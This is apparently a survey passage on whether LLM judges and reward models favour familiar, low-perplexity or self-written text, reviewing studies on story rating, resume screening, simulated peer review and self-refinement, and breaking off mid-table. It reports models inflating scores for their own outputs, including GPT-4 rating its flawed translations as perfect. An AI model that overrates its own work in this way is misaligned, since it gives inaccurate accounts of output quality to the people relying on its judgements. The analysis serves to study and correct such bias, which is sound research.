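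### What the labelling study implies about familiarity

The same paper argues that familiarity is not a substantial cause of self-preference in its setting. Each judge selects in a distinct pattern, so its own selections should be the most familiar to it, but the judges did not favour their own selections when the labels were absent.

This argument uses "familiarity" too broadly. The hypothesis concerns how easily a judge predicts the words of a text, and here every judge read sentences from the same pool, in shuffled order. A model may choose a sentence because it would make a good story, even if the model assigns its wording a low probability. The study did not measure perplexity, so we don't know whether each judge's own selections were more predictable to it. Because the study removed model-generated wording, it is a weak test of a preference for low-perplexity text.

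The label experiment cannot test whether judges prefer familiar text either. Before adding labels, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with others that the same judge had scored almost equally without labels. If familiarity had raised the scores of a judge's own selections, this matching would have removed the difference. Labels are a separate cause of bias that can exist alongside familiarity.

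Self-preference did persist under blind judging when the judges read generated text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 medical questions and ranked the answers, including their own, without knowing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the crossed panels, a general difference in quality cannot explain this.

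Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of 200 questions. A model may not be able to identify its own answer from a commercial name, whereas the label "your own selection" is unambiguous. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the labelling study. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the preference in blind tests depends on something in the generated answers. That could be predictability, but the medical answers also differed in content, length and formatting, and the judges may have weighted medical facts differently.

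### Following two model families through post-training

If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also teach the model to give predictable writing higher scores when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two model families with a public copy from each stage of training. OLMo-2 has four stages: pretraining, then training on example answers, on preferences, and on tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr starts from the pretrained Mistral-7B and adds training on example answers and then on preferences. All seven models have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

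Each model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers measured how predictable the stories were by scoring them with the pretrained model from the other family. The average loss on Zephyr's stories fell from 2.11 nats per token before post-training to 1.58 after training on example answers, which lowers the perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. The drop for OLMo-2 was smaller, and in both families it came almost entirely from training on example answers rather than from preference training.

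Each family also became more familiar with its own style. For every story, the researchers subtracted the pretrained model's surprisal from that of the fully trained model in the same family. This difference was 1.02 nats per token lower for stories from OLMo-2's final stage than for those from its pretrained stage. Some of the drop came from general chatbot style, which was also familiar to the other family's trained model. After the researchers subtracted the drop measured with that model, 0.69 nats remained for OLMo-2, and 0.26 of 0.57 nats for Zephyr. Using a judge from another developer would therefore remove only part of the familiarity. These figures are somewhat too large, though, because the first and last models in each family scored their own stories.

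All seven models then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Pretrained models often cannot follow instructions, so the researchers gave each judge a text ending in "The more better response is Response" (the grammar was a mistake) and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". After averaging over both orders, they fitted this equation:

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

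Here p is the probability that the judge chooses the first story, and each difference is the first story's value minus the second's. If b is negative, the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories. If post-training taught judges to prefer predictable writing, b should become more negative with each stage.

Before interpreting b, the researchers checked that each model could judge at all. They paired intact stories with copies whose words were shuffled, and required each model to prefer the intact version at least 80 percent of the time. The table shows the results for writing and judging together.

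| Model and training stage | Change in outsider's surprise at its stories | b as a judge | Intact story "better" | Intact story "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained | | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, example answers | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, preferences | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, pretrained | | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
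| Zephyr, example answers | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, preferences | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but no trained judge passed when asked which was more creative. Zephyr's second-stage model chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". The others mostly picked whichever story came first. The values of b in the table therefore come from the question about which story was better. A later check with correct grammar, on two of the judges, gave similar pass rates.

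The judges' preferences barely changed. In the main estimates, no trained judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point. OLMo-2's b went from −0.057 to −0.069. At the average difference between paired stories, 0.40 nats per token, the pretrained judge favoured the more predictable story by 2.3 percentage points and the final judge by 2.8. Zephyr's b moved in the opposite direction.

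The experiment used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a doubling of OLMo-2's small initial preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated one-sided 95 percent upper limits on the preference's growth of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with the widest differences in predictability. These limits rule out a large shift.

Other habits changed more. When asked about creativity, OLMo-2's judges came to favour longer stories, and the gap between their answers in the two orders grew from 0.15 to 0.37. But the same judges increasingly favoured shorter stories when asked which was better, so the effect of length depended on the question's wording.

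### Limits of the stage-by-stage comparison

Each pair contained stories from two different training stages. Later stages wrote more predictable stories, so a preference for predictable text and a preference for later stages would lead to nearly the same choices. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the equation and used only longer stories, b for OLMo-2's final judge was +0.011. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether any judge prefers predictable or unpredictable writing, only about how far that preference could have grown.

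The confound with stage could have hidden a growing bias only if the judges liked later-stage stories less for some other reason. One possible reason is that the researchers cut off every story at 220 tokens, so some of the longer ones ended mid-sentence. If later-stage stories were better, quality and familiarity would both have lowered b, and the small change would be stronger evidence against a growing bias.

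The study also left the trained judges' own perplexities out of its analysis. It measured surprise with the pretrained model from the story's family and, as a check, with the pretrained model from the judge's family. Post-training had changed these models' surprise by more than half a nat per token on some stories. A trained judge could therefore favour text that had become familiar to it during post-training without favouring text that was predictable to its pretrained version. The study is better evidence about predictability in general than about familiarity to the particular judge.

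### Judges that prefer less predictable stories

A large familiarity bias should at least make judges reluctant to favour the less predictable of two texts, but *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that judges favoured the less predictable text almost every time. In the study, a model trained to reason at length before answering and a model without that training each wrote a story from the same premise. GPT-5 and GPT-4o wrote 40 of these pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20. Seven students of English or psychology chose the better story in each pair. LLM judges built on two Llama models and a Qwen model rated every story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity.

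The LLM judges gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 59 of the 60 pairs, while people gave it 55.2 percent of their votes. Yet the reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs, measured with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges. Average perplexity was 16.3 for GPT-5 versus 9.5 for GPT-4o, and 8.9 for DeepSeek-R1 versus 5.1 for DeepSeek-V3, a difference of about 0.55 nats per token in both comparisons.

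The researchers rightly conclude that familiarity does not explain the judges' preference for reasoning models, since it should have favoured the other stories. But the judges could still have had a familiarity bias that something else outweighed. If they added half a point for each nat of familiarity, for example, the GPT-5 stories would lose about 0.27 points relative to GPT-4o's. The GPT-5 stories scored about 0.51 points higher, so their other advantages would have to be worth about 0.78 points.

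Better quality could explain some of that advantage for GPT-5, which won 60 to 63 percent of the students' votes against GPT-4o. It is a poor explanation for DeepSeek, because R1 won only 42.9 percent of the students' votes against V3, but the LLM judges preferred it in 19 of 20 pairs. These votes are weak evidence, because the students agreed with one another only slightly more than chance and none of the vote shares differed clearly from 50 percent. Still, the votes give no sign that R1's stories were so much better than V3's that quality could hide a strong bias in the judges.

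A feature that the judges like can outweigh familiarity even if it doesn't make a story better. Stories with shorter sentences got higher scores on most qualities, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of nearly equal length, so something else must have helped R1. The result therefore rules out familiarity as the dominant influence on these judges, but it does not show that b is zero. Testing whether the reasoning model's lead shrank as the perplexity gap widened, with sentence length and human votes held constant, would give a better estimate of b.

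### Attempts to vary familiarity alone

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove training stage as a confound by having one model, the final version of Zephyr, write pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They first asked it for a story to which it would give a probability below 10 percent. These stories were, if anything, slightly more predictable than ordinary ones. They tended to be about apocalypses and last calls, topics to which another model may well give a high probability after a request for something improbable.

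Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, by the 0.77 nats per token mentioned earlier, but also less coherent. The two researchers rated four pairs for coherence without knowing which story in each pair had the higher temperature. The ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5, while the high-temperature ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the worst, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, vanished centuries ago, and a character then asks why the river is missing from the map.

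The third method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Choosing the pairs with the widest gaps exaggerates the difference, because each gap is partly due to chance. So the researchers chose pairs using half of each story's tokens and measured the gap on the other half, where it fell from 0.26 to 0.18 nats. They then read the pair with the widest gap for each of four prompts. Of the four less predictable stories, two scored 1 and 2 for coherence, but the other two scored 4 and 4.5.

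The last two methods failed a quality standard that the researchers had set in advance, so they never showed these pairs to a judge. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read, so an LLM judge with the same preference might be right that those stories are better.

However, predictability and coherence can probably be separated in principle. The researchers took the three weakest of the less predictable stories, marked seven sentences that broke the stories' logic, and measured how surprising every sentence was. Only one of the seven was in the most surprising quarter of its story. More surprising sentences included an odd but harmless opening about a bill for "over a thousand cosmic surgeries". A better writer should be able to keep such surprises and avoid the contradictions.

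Another approach keeps the text the same and changes how often the model has seen it. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four small models act as social media users and scroll through five short feeds. One statement appeared in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. Over many runs, each of 100 statements was sometimes the repeated one and sometimes a new one, so differences between statements largely cancel out. The table shows how much repetition changed the average rating.

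| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition makes a statement much easier to predict the next time, so this is the closest existing test of whether familiarity raises scores when the words stay the same. The effects were large for Qwen and Gemma, but the other two models showed little or no increase. Repetition could also raise ratings for reasons other than familiarity. It may be a sign that a claim in a feed is more important, and a model that has already shared or commented on a statement may rate it to match what it did before. The models also rated single claims, not the quality of a piece of writing.

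Familiarity also varies between single words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score individual words as answers to questions about the best, greatest and worst thing. For the "best" question, all ten gave higher scores to more frequent words. Because positive words are more common in English, the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. The effect then remained statistically significant in only two models for "best", but in eight for "worst". Some reward models therefore seem to favour common words for reasons other than how positive they are, although a common word may also be a more sensible answer.

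*Perplexity Trap* uses statistics to isolate the effect in search engines. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) compares documents with nearly the same meaning but different perplexity, and tests whether models that retrieve documents give the more predictable ones higher relevance scores. Even slight differences in meaning could distort a direct comparison, so the researchers used the document's source, a person or a language model, as what statisticians call an instrument. They first predicted each document's perplexity from its source alone, then tested whether that predicted perplexity was related to the relevance score. With two sources, the calculation amounts to this:

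effect of perplexity = difference in average score / difference in average perplexity

The estimates indicated that lower perplexity raised relevance scores. The method requires that the source affect the score only through perplexity. That assumption is easier to defend for search, where relevance depends mostly on meaning, than for judging prose. A language model's rewrite may also be clearer, longer or better organised, and a judge of writing should consider clarity and organisation.

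### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would give a judge texts of equal quality that differ in how familiar they are to it. None of the experiments above does this for full-length writing, but their methods could be combined to do so.

One version of the experiment would keep the same judge and vary the text. The pairs could come from skilled human writers or from a stronger model than Zephyr, as long as the judge did not write them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a way to build them. The researchers made a second version of each response that amplified one feature, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and compared the choices of models trained on preferences with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases across the features tested. An experiment on familiarity could test the synonym swaps suggested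 earlier in the same way, after checking that they raised the judge's perplexity.

Stories matched on human ratings can still differ in quality on average, because ratings are noisy. Suppose that predictable stories have an average quality of 3.5 and unpredictable ones 3.0, and that half the variation in ratings within each group is noise. If one story from each group is rated 4, the best estimate of its true quality is halfway between its rating and its group's average. The estimate is 3.75 for the predictable story and 3.5 for the unpredictable one, so a judge that picks the predictable story would be right slightly more often than not. A second group of readers should therefore rate the chosen pairs again, and the researchers should keep a set of pairs in which the new ratings show no average difference between predictable and unpredictable stories.

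The experiment would also need many pairs. If an unbiased judge chooses the predictable text 50 percent of the time and a biased judge 55 percent, a study needs about 780 independent pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. For a bias of 2 percentage points, it needs about 4,900. Nik Khah and Bahreini had 200 pairs from ten prompts.

A second version would hold the text fixed and vary the judge. Researchers could take two copies of an open pretrained model and continue pretraining each on a different style of writing, A or B, with equal amounts of text of similar quality. Both copies would then get the same post-training and rate the same new texts in both styles, written by people. The effect of familiarity is the difference between these two differences:

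effect = (copy A's score − copy B's score, on texts in style A) − (copy A's score − copy B's score, on texts in style B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that copy A gives average scores of 7.2 to style A and 6.8 to style B, while copy B gives 6.9 and 7.0. Copy A's score is 0.3 higher than copy B's for style A and 0.2 lower for style B, so the effect is 0.3 − (−0.2), or 0.5 points. Any difference between the copies in how high they score everything, or between the styles in quality, cancels out. The same calculation with log-likelihoods in place of scores shows how much the training changed familiarity. If that change were 0.8 nats per token, the effect on scores would be 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.6 points per nat.

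The extra pretraining could also improve a copy's understanding of the style it was trained on, which may be a good reason for it to score texts in that style higher. To check, researchers could plant contradictions in some of the texts. Better understanding should help the copy find more of the contradictions in its own style and lead it to lower those scores, whereas a familiarity bias would raise its scores for that style even when the contradictions made the texts plainly worse.

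This version could also separate predictability from resemblance to pretraining data, because the researchers would know exactly what each copy was trained on. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the link between training data and a model's judgements can be measured. It counted how often people, places and other entities appeared in the open corpus used to train OLMo, and found that models' judgements of popularity followed those counts more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia. Frequent mentions are reasonable evidence of popularity, which is not the same as quality. But researchers could count phrases in each copy's training data in the same way, and then make the comparison of equally predictable texts suggested earlier for OLMo-2.

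## Comparisons of human-written and machine-written text

If LLM judges overrate text that is easy for them to predict, they should favour machine writing over human writing more strongly than people do. Researchers can test this by giving the same texts to models and to human readers. General leniency raises both kinds of text equally, so what matters is the gap between them:

excess gap = judge's gap − readers' gap

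Each gap is the average score for machine text minus the average score for human text. A positive excess gap means that the judge rates machine text higher, relative to human text, than the readers do.

### Short stories

Tutone and colleagues collected 200 stories whose ratings allow this calculation on eleven scales. The human stories came from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 stories from other prompts on the same forum. A group of 115 volunteers and one LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them. The judge rated each quality in a separate prompt so that its score for fluency, for example, could not influence its score for originality.

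| Quality | Readers' gap | Judge's gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
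| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.23 |

On average, readers rated the machine stories 0.14 points higher than the human ones and the judge rated them 0.40 points higher, a difference of 0.26. The differences for single qualities are less certain. Based on the published standard errors, only four are more than twice their standard error: those for novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity.

The two negative figures are misleading because the judge's scores were close to the top of the scale. The judge gave every machine story the maximum of 5 for creativity and gave the human stories an average of 4.90, so its gap could not have been larger than 0.10. The same happened with elaboration, where the human stories averaged 4.86. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the scores helps a little. On creativity, this makes the judge's gap about 0.35 standard deviations and the readers'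 gap about 0.12. Some of that difference comes from noise in the readers' scores, which widens their spread.

Machine translation of the human stories may have exaggerated the excess. Readers could choose between English and Italian, and 91 percent were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many readers probably saw a version without the original's slips and awkward sentences. That would raise the human stories' ratings, particularly for fluency, and shrink the readers' gap.

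Tutone and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with each story's perplexity under the same model. All eleven correlations were negative, meaning that more predictable stories tended to score higher. This was true even for originality and novelty, where the correlation was moderately strong.

The judge's scores fell as perplexity rose, which could reflect either a familiarity bias or the pooling of human and machine stories. If machine stories have lower perplexity and the judge favours them for any reason, its pooled scores will fall as perplexity rises. Separate results for each kind of story are therefore more informative. Among the machine stories, the judge's scores had a very weak positive correlation with perplexity, but nearly all of those scores were 5, which left little variation to explain. Among the human stories, higher perplexity mostly went with lower ratings from both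 the judge and the readers, so the judge may have shared the readers' dislike of confusing prose.

### Advertisements, abstracts and film summaries

Pairwise choices avoid ceiling effects. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. The same five models had written the machine descriptions. The items were 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to recommend one item. The researchers also asked people to choose when the machine text was by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

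| Item | Writer of machine text | People chose machine text | Models chose machine text | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The models favoured machine text more than people did in five of the six comparisons. However, the human baseline comes from only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The excess of 53 points for products is convincing even with so few people, but those of 11 or 12 points could reflect these assistants' tastes.

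The descriptions also differed in content. For films, the models received only the title and year and summarized the plot from memory, so a summary could win because it mentioned a more appealing part of the story. The product descriptions were better matched, because GPT-4 first extracted the facts from the human advertisement and the models wrote from those facts.

Because every model judged every other model's text, the data can also show whether models preferred their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices, adjusting for each writer's general appeal and each judge's general leaning, as in the crossed panels. After these adjustments, the own-model premium, which is the extra share of choices a model's text wins when that model is the judge, was 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly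 have detected a premium of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which the paper declares as a competing interest, but the counts are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, in 77 to 95 percent of cases. This casts doubt on the idea that familiarity causes the preference, because a model usually finds its own text the easiest to predict. For example, if other models' text were 0.5 nats per token more predictable to a judge than human text, and its own text 0.75 nats more predictable, familiarity alone would make the judge's preference for machine text about 50 percent stronger when the text was its own. The measured increase is much smaller. Neither study measured perplexity, though, and familiarity could still be the cause if these models predicted one another's product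 descriptions about as well as their own.

The order of the texts hid part of the model's preference for machine text. In the median run that recorded positions, the model chose by position alone for 40 percent of the items, which count as ties. If position also decided 40 percent of the film choices, an overall rate of 70 percent for machine text would mean a rate of 83 percent among the remaining choices.

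### Resumes and news summaries

Models' shared preference for machine-written text also appears in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 resumes that people wrote before chatbots became common. They removed the opening summary from each and had several models write a replacement from the rest of the resume. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

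The researchers adjusted for quality using a regression that included length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the resume, and separately using the choices of 18 recruited readers. The remaining bias against human summaries ranged from 67 to 82 percent for the major models. These figures are the difference between two probabilities, so 82 percent means that the model chose its own version about 91 percent of the time and the human one about 9 percent. The regression adjusts only for the features included in it, so it would not account for other flaws, for example if a summary left out the applicant's main achievement.

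Preferences between two machine-written summaries were much less regular. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69 percent and over GPT-4o's by 28 percent, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own.

Small models also prefer machine-written text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters choose between human and machine summaries of about 100 words. They rarely chose the human summary, even when the other came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. The preference was stronger when the two summaries had fewer words and phrases in common. This is little evidence of the cause, because any preference will have less effect when two texts are nearly identical. The study also had no human raters, so the machine summaries may have been better.

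### Research papers

Peer review is a harder test, because a reviewer should care more about the research than the prose. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 real submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and 100 papers that DeepSeek models wrote from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 acted as all the reviewers and the meta-reviewer. It scored each paper from 1 to 10, and the conference accepted papers that averaged at least 6. In a separate check on real submissions, the simulated decisions matched the real ones 73.7 percent of the time.

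Machine-written papers scored 6.21 on average and human-written papers 5.94. The difference is small, but many papers were close to the acceptance threshold, so the conference accepted 78 percent of the machine papers and 49 percent of the human ones. The machine papers did not deserve this advantage on scientific grounds, because the system had predicted the results of its experiments to save time instead of running them.

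Other models shared DeepSeek-R1's preference for the machine papers, so the preference is not explained by DeepSeek-R1 reviewing work by its own family. On the three of ten topics that other models also reviewed, DeepSeek-R1 scored the machine papers 0.26 points higher than the human ones, GPT-4o scored them 0.18 higher and a Gemini model scored them 0.35 higher.

The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the machine paper had the largest lead and asked 13 computer scientists, three of whom co-wrote the study, which paper was better. Each pair received two judgments. The computer scientists preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7 percent) and the machine paper in 10 (33.3 percent), and called the other three ties. This difference could easily happen by chance if people had no preference. The pairs with the largest leads are also the ones where the simulated reviewers were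 most likely to be wrong, so the result does not show how much those reviewers overrate a typical machine paper.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to isolating style. A model rephrased human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. Scores rose as the model rephrased more of the text, from 5.69 for the originals to 5.94 at 40 percent. This 0.25 increase is nearly as large as the difference in scores between human and machine papers. However, no people were asked whether the rephrased versions were better.

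It is also unclear whether polishing made the papers more predictable, because the researchers did not measure perplexity. Machine papers had longer words than human papers and a larger share of distinct words (0.43 against 0.26, partly because the machine papers were shorter). Polishing moved the human papers in the same direction on both measures, which would normally raise perplexity. Tone may also have influenced the scores. Human papers got lower scores when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "failure", but machine papers did not, and they discussed such subjects in a more positive tone.

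### When people prefer machine text

The results of these comparisons depend on who judges the writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), graduates of leading American writing programmes and three chatbots wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 of the graduates and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages in pairs, without knowing who wrote them, and chose the better-written one. The graduates never judged their own work.

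The study's model estimates that trained writers chose the machine passage in about 27 percent of pairs (odds ratio 0.13) and general readers in about 57 percent (odds ratio 1.82). An LLM judge that chose it 57 percent of the time would be unbiased by the general readers' standard but 30 percentage points too generous by the writers' standard. The writers' standard is more consistent, because they agreed with one another more (kappa 0.41) than the general readers did (kappa 0.08, barely above chance).

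The trained writers did not dislike all machine text. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, the writers chose the machine passage in about 58 percent of pairs and the general readers in about 70 percent. Fine-tuning also removed the usual marks of chatbot prose. A detector flagged 97 percent of the ordinary machine passages but only 3 percent of those from the fine-tuned models. The writers probably objected to habits such as clichés, which are by definition easy to predict. If LLM judges fail to penalise clichés, they will rate ordinary chatbot prose higher than these writers do.

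Experts can like machine-polished writing in their own field. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) showed 20 language-technology researchers passages from scientific papers, each paired with a version improved by GPT-3.5. The researchers found the improved versions clearer and more exciting, by 0.38 and 0.26 standard deviations, but hardly more trustworthy. In interviews afterwards, several expressed negative views of LLM writing. Human reviewers may therefore also add some of the points that simulated reviewers add for polishing.

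A rubric can also favour machine text, whether a person or a model applies it. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three university students of Korean gave to six essays by schoolchildren and 24 by language models. The machine essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100 and the children's essays 53.4, a lead of 18.35 points. Spelling and an appropriately formal register accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7 percent. All three readers gave every machine essay full marks for spelling.

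The children's essays had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing, although the readers' scores on these criteria agreed poorly. The machine-written essays' overall lead shrank from 24.75 points against elementary pupils to 8.63 against high-school pupils, but these figures are rough because there were only two student essays at each level. The readers had helped to write the rubric after learning the sources of an earlier set of essays, and they guessed each essay's source while scoring it. Their opinions of machine text may therefore have affected the marks.

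An LLM judge that used this rubric and gave the machine essays 18 more points would reproduce the human result. If it also rated them higher on creativity, it would be overrating them on that criterion, and the error might not show in the total.

### Why overrating machine text is not necessarily a familiarity bias

Even where a judge clearly overrates machine text, none of the studies above establishes that predictability is the reason. Machine text also has fewer spelling mistakes, a more positive tone and a more uniform structure, and a judge could give too much weight to any of these. An average difference in scores between only two groups of texts cannot show which feature is responsible.

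The average excess in the story study, 0.26 points, allows a rough check of whether familiarity could explain it. If the machine stories were 0.25 nats per token more predictable, as GPT-5.4's rewrites of personal stories were under GPT-2, familiarity could explain the whole excess only if the judge's scores rose by about one point for each nat per token. Doubling a text's perplexity would then lower its score by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. An effect that large should be visible among the human stories alone, where machine authorship plays no part.

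Tutone and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could test for this effect without collecting new ratings. The test would be to subtract the readers' scores from the judge's for each of the 100 human-written stories and check whether the difference rises as perplexity falls. With only about two ratings per story, it could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

Conversely, where machine text is harder to predict than a person's, a familiarity bias would help the human writer.

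### How inflated ratings spread

Inflated scores do more harm when people act on them. For example, developers often generate several answers to each prompt, keep the one that a judge or reward model scores highest, and train the next model on those answers. Any bias in the scores then influences what that model learns to write.

The linear model of the bias shows how much difference this could make. Suppose quality and familiarity vary independently between a model's answers, and the judge makes no other errors. The share of the improvement in score that is inflation is then:

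inflated share = variance of the bias / (variance of quality + variance of the bias)

The bias is the number of points the judge adds for familiarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the bias has a standard deviation of 0.2. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers then raises the average score by 0.83 points, of which 0.11 points, or 14 percent, come from the bias. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score rises by only 0.34 points, but 80 percent of that comes from the bias. If the judge adds half a point for each nat of lower log perplexity, the answers chosen in this second case will also have a perplexity about 42 percent lower than average.

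A model trained on answers that a judge selected will write more predictable text, and the same judge will score it higher. The developer sees the higher score as progress, but human readers may notice little except that the answers have become more alike. Each repetition should bring a smaller gain, because the answers vary less. The danger is greatest for models that are already good. Their answers differ least in quality, so a scoring shift of a few points, like the one GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench, could decide most of the judge's choices.

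An early experiment on self-refinement shows scores rising without human approval. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models translated sentences into English, then criticised and revised their translations ten times. A model kept a revision only if its own score for it was higher. The scale ran from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors. A graduate student used the same scale to score 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after the process.

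The student's scores did not measurably improve for any model. GPT-4's overrating of its own translations grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's grew from 9.62 to 17.6. In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes as one about rats that had developed it, and two revisions changed little except the phrasing. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

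Part of this growth can arise without a preference for any kind of text. If a judge's scores contain random error and the model keeps a revision only when its score rises, the kept scores will tend to be too high. Among eleven equally good versions scored with a random error of standard deviation 4 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average, which is close to GPT-4's increase of 6.5 points. This selection effect cannot explain the 8 points by which GPT-4 overrated its first translations, because no selection had happened yet.

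The simulated conference, a newer test, gave more encouraging results. Li, Gu and colleagues had a model revise the rejected papers using the simulated reviews. The average score of the 22 rejected machine papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09, and that of 35 rejected human papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02. Some of the improvement was real. Two of the researchers compared the relevant passages in the machine papers before and after revision, and agreed that the revisions had addressed 81 of the reviewers' complaints, a little under half of those that rewriting could fix.

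After revision, the machine-written papers scored 0.30 points higher with DeepSeek-R1, whose reviews had guided the revision, but only 0.19 higher with Qwen3, 0.10 higher with GPT-4o and no higher with Gemini. DeepSeek-R1's low first scores had also determined which papers were revised, so its second scores would probably have been higher even without any changes. However, all the machine-written papers had passed after two revisions, while 5 percent of the human-written papers were still failing after five.

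Selection can also change how people write. Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written resumes. Applicants who learn this have a reason to switch to the employer's model. If all applicants switch, the advantage disappears, but their resumes become more alike, and later models may learn from them.

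## Corrections to the judge and what they show about the cause

Researchers have tried to correct LLM judges by changing their scores, their prompts and their internal activations. These attempts also test the familiarity hypothesis. If predictable wording causes much of the overrating, a correction aimed at likelihood should remove more of the error than one that ignores it. The test is rough because a correction can help without addressing the cause. For instance, when Ohi and colleagues put biased examples in the prompt, the judge's agreement with people improved even where likelihood bias did not fall.

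### Subtracting likelihood from the score

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, came closest to a correction aimed at likelihood. They scored answers by their log-probability under text-davinci-003, then subtracted the score from davinci-002, a version without instruction training:

corrected score = score from instruction-trained model − α × score from base model

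Both scores were rescaled to the same range before one was subtracted from the other. A fluent answer that ignores the instruction should score well under both models, so the subtraction lowers its final score.

They tested this on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. One part contains natural pairs. In the other four, the worse answer is meant to look better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each score identified the right answer.

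| Part of LLMBar | Uncorrected | Corrected | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70.0 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
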